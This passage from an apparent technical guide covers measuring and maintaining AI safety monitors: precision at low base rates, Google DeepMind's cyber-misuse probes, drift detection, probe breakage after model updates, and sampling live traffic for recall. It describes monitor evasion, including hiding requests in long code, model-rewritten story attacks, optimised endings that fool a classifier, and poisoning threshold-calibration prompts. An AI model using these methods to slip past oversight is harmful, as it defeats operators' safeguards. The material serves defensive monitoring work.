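| The inputs | Users start pasting in whole code repositories | The effect, if the OOD set contains similar texts |
| The base rate, the share of real traffic that is truly harmful | Half of the test set is harmful, but only one real request in 10,000 | Nothing directly, but the builder can calculate the effect |
| The safety policy | The service starts to allow questions about drug doses | The effect, once annotators relabel the test set |
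| The users' behaviour | Attackers discover wording that the monitor passes | Only the effect of attacks that somebody has recorded |
| The monitored model | The developer releases a new version | Nothing about a probe, until the builder runs the texts through the new model |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set covers only the kinds of new input that its builders anticipated, so the threat-model coverage gap applies here too. Updating the monitored model is mainly a problem for probes, which read its internal activations. A guard model reads text, so an update affects it only by changing the replies it classifies.

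Many assistants now work as agents, which changes what a monitor has to read. *AgentHazard* (2026) breaks harmful computer tasks into steps that look harmless individually. No guard model flagged more than 5% of the first steps, which may be reasonable. But when all the steps were joined, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 27% of the tasks, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. *AgentHazard* attributes the low detection rates to the training data, because the Qwen3Guard models scored almost the same despite differing greatly in size. However, those models also share a safety policy, so the comparison can't separate the policy's effect from the data's.

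### What the base rate does to precision

Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On a balanced test of 20,000 texts, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful texts and 100 of the 10,000 safe ones. Its precision is 9,000 / 9,100, or about 99%.

Now suppose that one real request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe requests, so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. Reviewers would read 111 false alarms for every real case.

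With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

| Base rate | Precision at 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

At the lowest of these base rates, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct. To confirm a rate that low, the builder would need to test the monitor on roughly 33,000 safe texts without a single false alarm, because if a monitor flags none of *n* safe texts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*.

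The formula also assumes that the safe texts in the test resemble those in the service. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports ShieldGemma's recall at thresholds that flag 1% of safe texts. Recall was 80% to 95% when the safe texts were everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous but are safe. WildGuard's recall was at least 97.5% in both cases, so a builder who compared the two models only on everyday instructions would greatly underestimate the difference between them.

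### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test for their cyberattack probes that deliberately includes several changes of this kind. The table shows which kinds of text they used at each stage.

| Kind of text | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
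| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks in known jailbreak formats | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test stages. The short ordinary prompts used in training came from one Google product, and those used in validation and testing came from another. From the second product, the team used only prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only coding prompts for the test, so the threshold was tested on a kind of traffic that had not been used to choose it.

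The team chose the threshold on the validation data, using the weighted average of error rates described earlier. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Ordinary traffic needs such a high weight because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a one-percentage-point rise in the false positive rate adds about 10,000 false alarms per million requests, while a one-point rise in recall catches one more attack. The validation data had one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks, so at that base rate one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

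The team also used the weighted error to rank its monitors on the test data, but the published totals don't match the stated weights. The individual error rates produce those totals only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% instead of 2.6%. The four probes in the next table rank in the same order with either weight.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
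|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention (selected), without long inputs in training | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |

A mean-pooled linear probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a 50-token attack scores 10 and each token of ordinary code scores −0.1. The attack averages 10 on its own, but inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −0.1, almost the same as without the attack. A test that contains only short inputs would not show that the probe misses the attack in long ones.

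An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but in a very long text the other tokens can still outweigh those of the attack. Adding long inputs to the training data cut the probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the lack of such examples clearly mattered. Adding them also made training 22 times as expensive.

Changing the architecture worked nearly as well. The rolling attention probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so the surrounding code can't dilute the attack's score. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks without training on any long inputs. If a monitor fails on a new kind of input, its builder should therefore look at how it combines evidence before paying for more data.

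Keeping the highest score gives a longer text more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts. The selected probe also missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, and the training data had included only 41 attacks of that kind.

### How realistic the long and multi-turn tests are

The team constructed the long prompts rather than collecting them from users. It took a short request, had Gemini recall related code repositories, and placed the request before the repositories, after them, or just before the last one. The long ordinary prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. Of the 2,147 long attacks, the team removed 1,711 to prevent data leakage, because their requests also appeared in the short training data. The published percentages for most of the probes fit a final test set of 231 long attacks.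 The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate would then be seven misses, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%.

These prompts are a good test of whether a probe can find a short harmful request in a lot of harmless code. A real attacker could instead spread the harm across a large program in which no ten tokens look suspicious, and the rolling probe might then lose its advantage. Many real inputs are also of medium length, rather than very short or very long.

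The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that start innocently and become openly malicious, while a careful attacker might hide their intent throughout. The study provides strong evidence that long inputs can defeat a probe that works well on short ones, but much weaker evidence of how many real long attacks the improved probes would catch.

The rewritten attacks simulate users who adapt. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a story with the same request inside, and another program checked that the answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these, compared with 9% of the originals and 2% of attacks in known jailbreak formats. A good score on public jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks, so the weakness is not specific to probes.

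Attackers can also keep trying. In a separate experiment, the best version of the attack got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer in 26% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are much harder to disguise than others. Even so, recall on single prompts overstates the protection against a persistent user.

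### Watching the scores for signs of change

Gold labels for live traffic arrive slowly, if at all, so a builder may want an automatic warning that something has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a program that compares a monitor's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. The program raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic exceeds a threshold. This statistic is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below the same score. For example, if 90% of the earlier scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at that score is 0.3.

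Leong ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of new text, including paraphrases and jailbreaks. Each trial began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of the new kind. In 694 trials (86.8%), the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without the change. The other 106 trials failed because of false alarms, and every changed stream set off an alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm went off an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

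The trials were easier than real monitoring because traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the program detected 80% of the changes only when at least 20% of the prompts were of the new kind. A method that adds up small deviations over time did so at 4%, after about 930 prompts. A new harm that makes up one request in 10,000 is 400 times rarer than that 4%.

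Harmless but varied traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate of one classifier's detector rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Builders should therefore calibrate such a detector on their service's own traffic, and recalibrate it when a new product or group of users changes that traffic.

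Scores can change without a fall in accuracy. If a news story prompts many users to ask about a scam, scores may rise even though the monitor labels every request correctly. Accuracy can also fall with little change in scores. Leong streamed 22 attacks with endings optimised to fool one of the classifiers. That classifier scored most of them at about 0.01, like harmless prompts, and the detector missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. An alarm is a good reason to label some recent traffic, but the absence of an alarm is no evidence that recall has held up.

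### Probes after a model update

A probe's weights only make sense for the activations it was trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. The tests covered four subjects, twelve kinds of update and several layers, and produced 2,520 results.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by at least 5 points in only 2% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for private information were affected most, with a drop of that size in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests that the model should refuse.

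The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. In a sample of cases, new probes trained on these activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels. This involved running the same prompts through both versions of the model and learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a targeted test, this method repaired all 111 probes that needed it. However, a repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which would not be good enough for many services. The two models are also fairly small, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

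Bakker and Louizos tried to prevent the problem instead, with probes that read how a text's activations relate to those of fixed reference examples.

AUC can stay high even when a model update ruins the threshold. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, the ranking of the texts and the AUC stay the same, but a safe text that scored 0.45 now scores 0.55 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in 18 comparisons between public model versions. They set each threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward.

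The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUC in the study changed by more than 0.006. None of the 18 probes would have counted as out of date under Duan's AUC criteria. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's recall dropped from 74% to 37% and its false positives almost disappeared. This failure is harder to notice, because a team watching only its review queue might take it for an improvement.

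Eight of the ten large rises came from a group that mostly covered changes from a base model to its first chat version. Most deployed systems already use a chat model, and six of the nine comparisons in the other group stayed within a factor of two. The groups also differ in their data and prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the lower risk.

Resetting the threshold takes little work. The builder keeps a set of safe prompts, scores them with the updated model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this in nine comparisons, and the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

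The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten of the safe prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rises sharply. After this attack, the reset probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. A builder should therefore also test recall on a separate set of labelled harmful prompts after every update.

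### Measuring recall on live traffic

Many teams already review what their monitor flags, but those reviews can measure only precision. A harmful request that scores near zero never reaches the review queue. If the team retrains the monitor only on the queue, precision may rise with each version while the monitor keeps missing all of these requests.

User complaints reveal only some of the harm that occurs in deployment. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. On a chatbot, complaints can also miss harmful responses, because a user who asks for something harmful and gets it has no reason to complain.

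The remedy is to sample the traffic that the monitor passed as well:

1. Pick a period, such as a week, and list every request with its score and the monitor's decision. Include requests that the monitor failed to score.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged requests and a larger one from the rest, and record each request's chance of selection.
3. Have annotators label both samples under the policy in force that week, without seeing the monitor's scores.
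4. Estimate the number of harmful requests in each group and calculate recall with a confidence interval.
5. Read the misses, find out what they have in common, and use them to improve the dataset.

If *F* is the estimated number of harmful requests that the monitor flagged and *M* the estimated number that it missed, then

recall = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The uncertainty in *M* can be very large. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 90 harmful requests and misses 10, which are among 989,911 unflagged requests. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests will most likely contain none of the 10. If it contains none, the upper limit on the share of misses is 0.03% by the 3/*n* rule, or about 297 requests. Even if the count of 90 is exact, the lower limit on recall is 90 / (90 + 297), or 23%. To raise that limit to 80%, the team would need to label about 132,000 unflagged requests and find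 no misses.

Risk scores can make the sampling more efficient. At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item eligible. The estimate corrects for these unequal chances by weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10 items. Dobi and colleagues never use the score as a label, so a harmful item with a low score still counts fully if the sample includes it.

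In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) use this weighting but also divide the traffic into groups and sample each group in proportion to its size. With 100 labels on a test of handwritten digits, the mean squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from plain random sampling. With 500 labels on credit data, it was lower by a factor of only 1.4. They tested images and tables, so a builder should run a trial on text before relying on similar gains.

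Weighting by score helps most with misses just below the threshold. It does little for harmful requests that the monitor scores as completely safe, because they are the least likely to enter the sample. When one does, it may count as thousands of requests and raise the estimate sharply. Part of the labelling budget should therefore go to a plain random sample of low-scoring traffic, even though most of those labels will be "safe".

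Language models make it affordable to label samples of this size. Dobi and colleagues report that using them cut labelling costs more than tenfold. But when harms are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of the findings false. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of safe items as harmful, about half of the items it marks as harmful are safe. In the sample of 132,000 requests, the same error rate would produce about 132 false findings, alongside one or two real misses. People can easily check that many, so a language model can label every request and people can review the ones it marks as harmful. They should also check a random selection of the ones it marks as safe.

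The fix for a miss depends on its cause. If the policy does not mention the harm, the team needs a new rule or category before it collects more examples. If the dataset covers the harm but only in different wording, the team can collect requests worded like the missed one, along with matching hard negatives. If a changed threshold or a model update caused the miss, the team may not need new training data.

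A handful of misses is too few to train on, but red teamers can use them to decide what to try next. The team should keep some of the real misses out of training to check whether the next version catches them. It should also draw a fresh random sample after each release, since a retrained monitor may miss requests that the old one caught.
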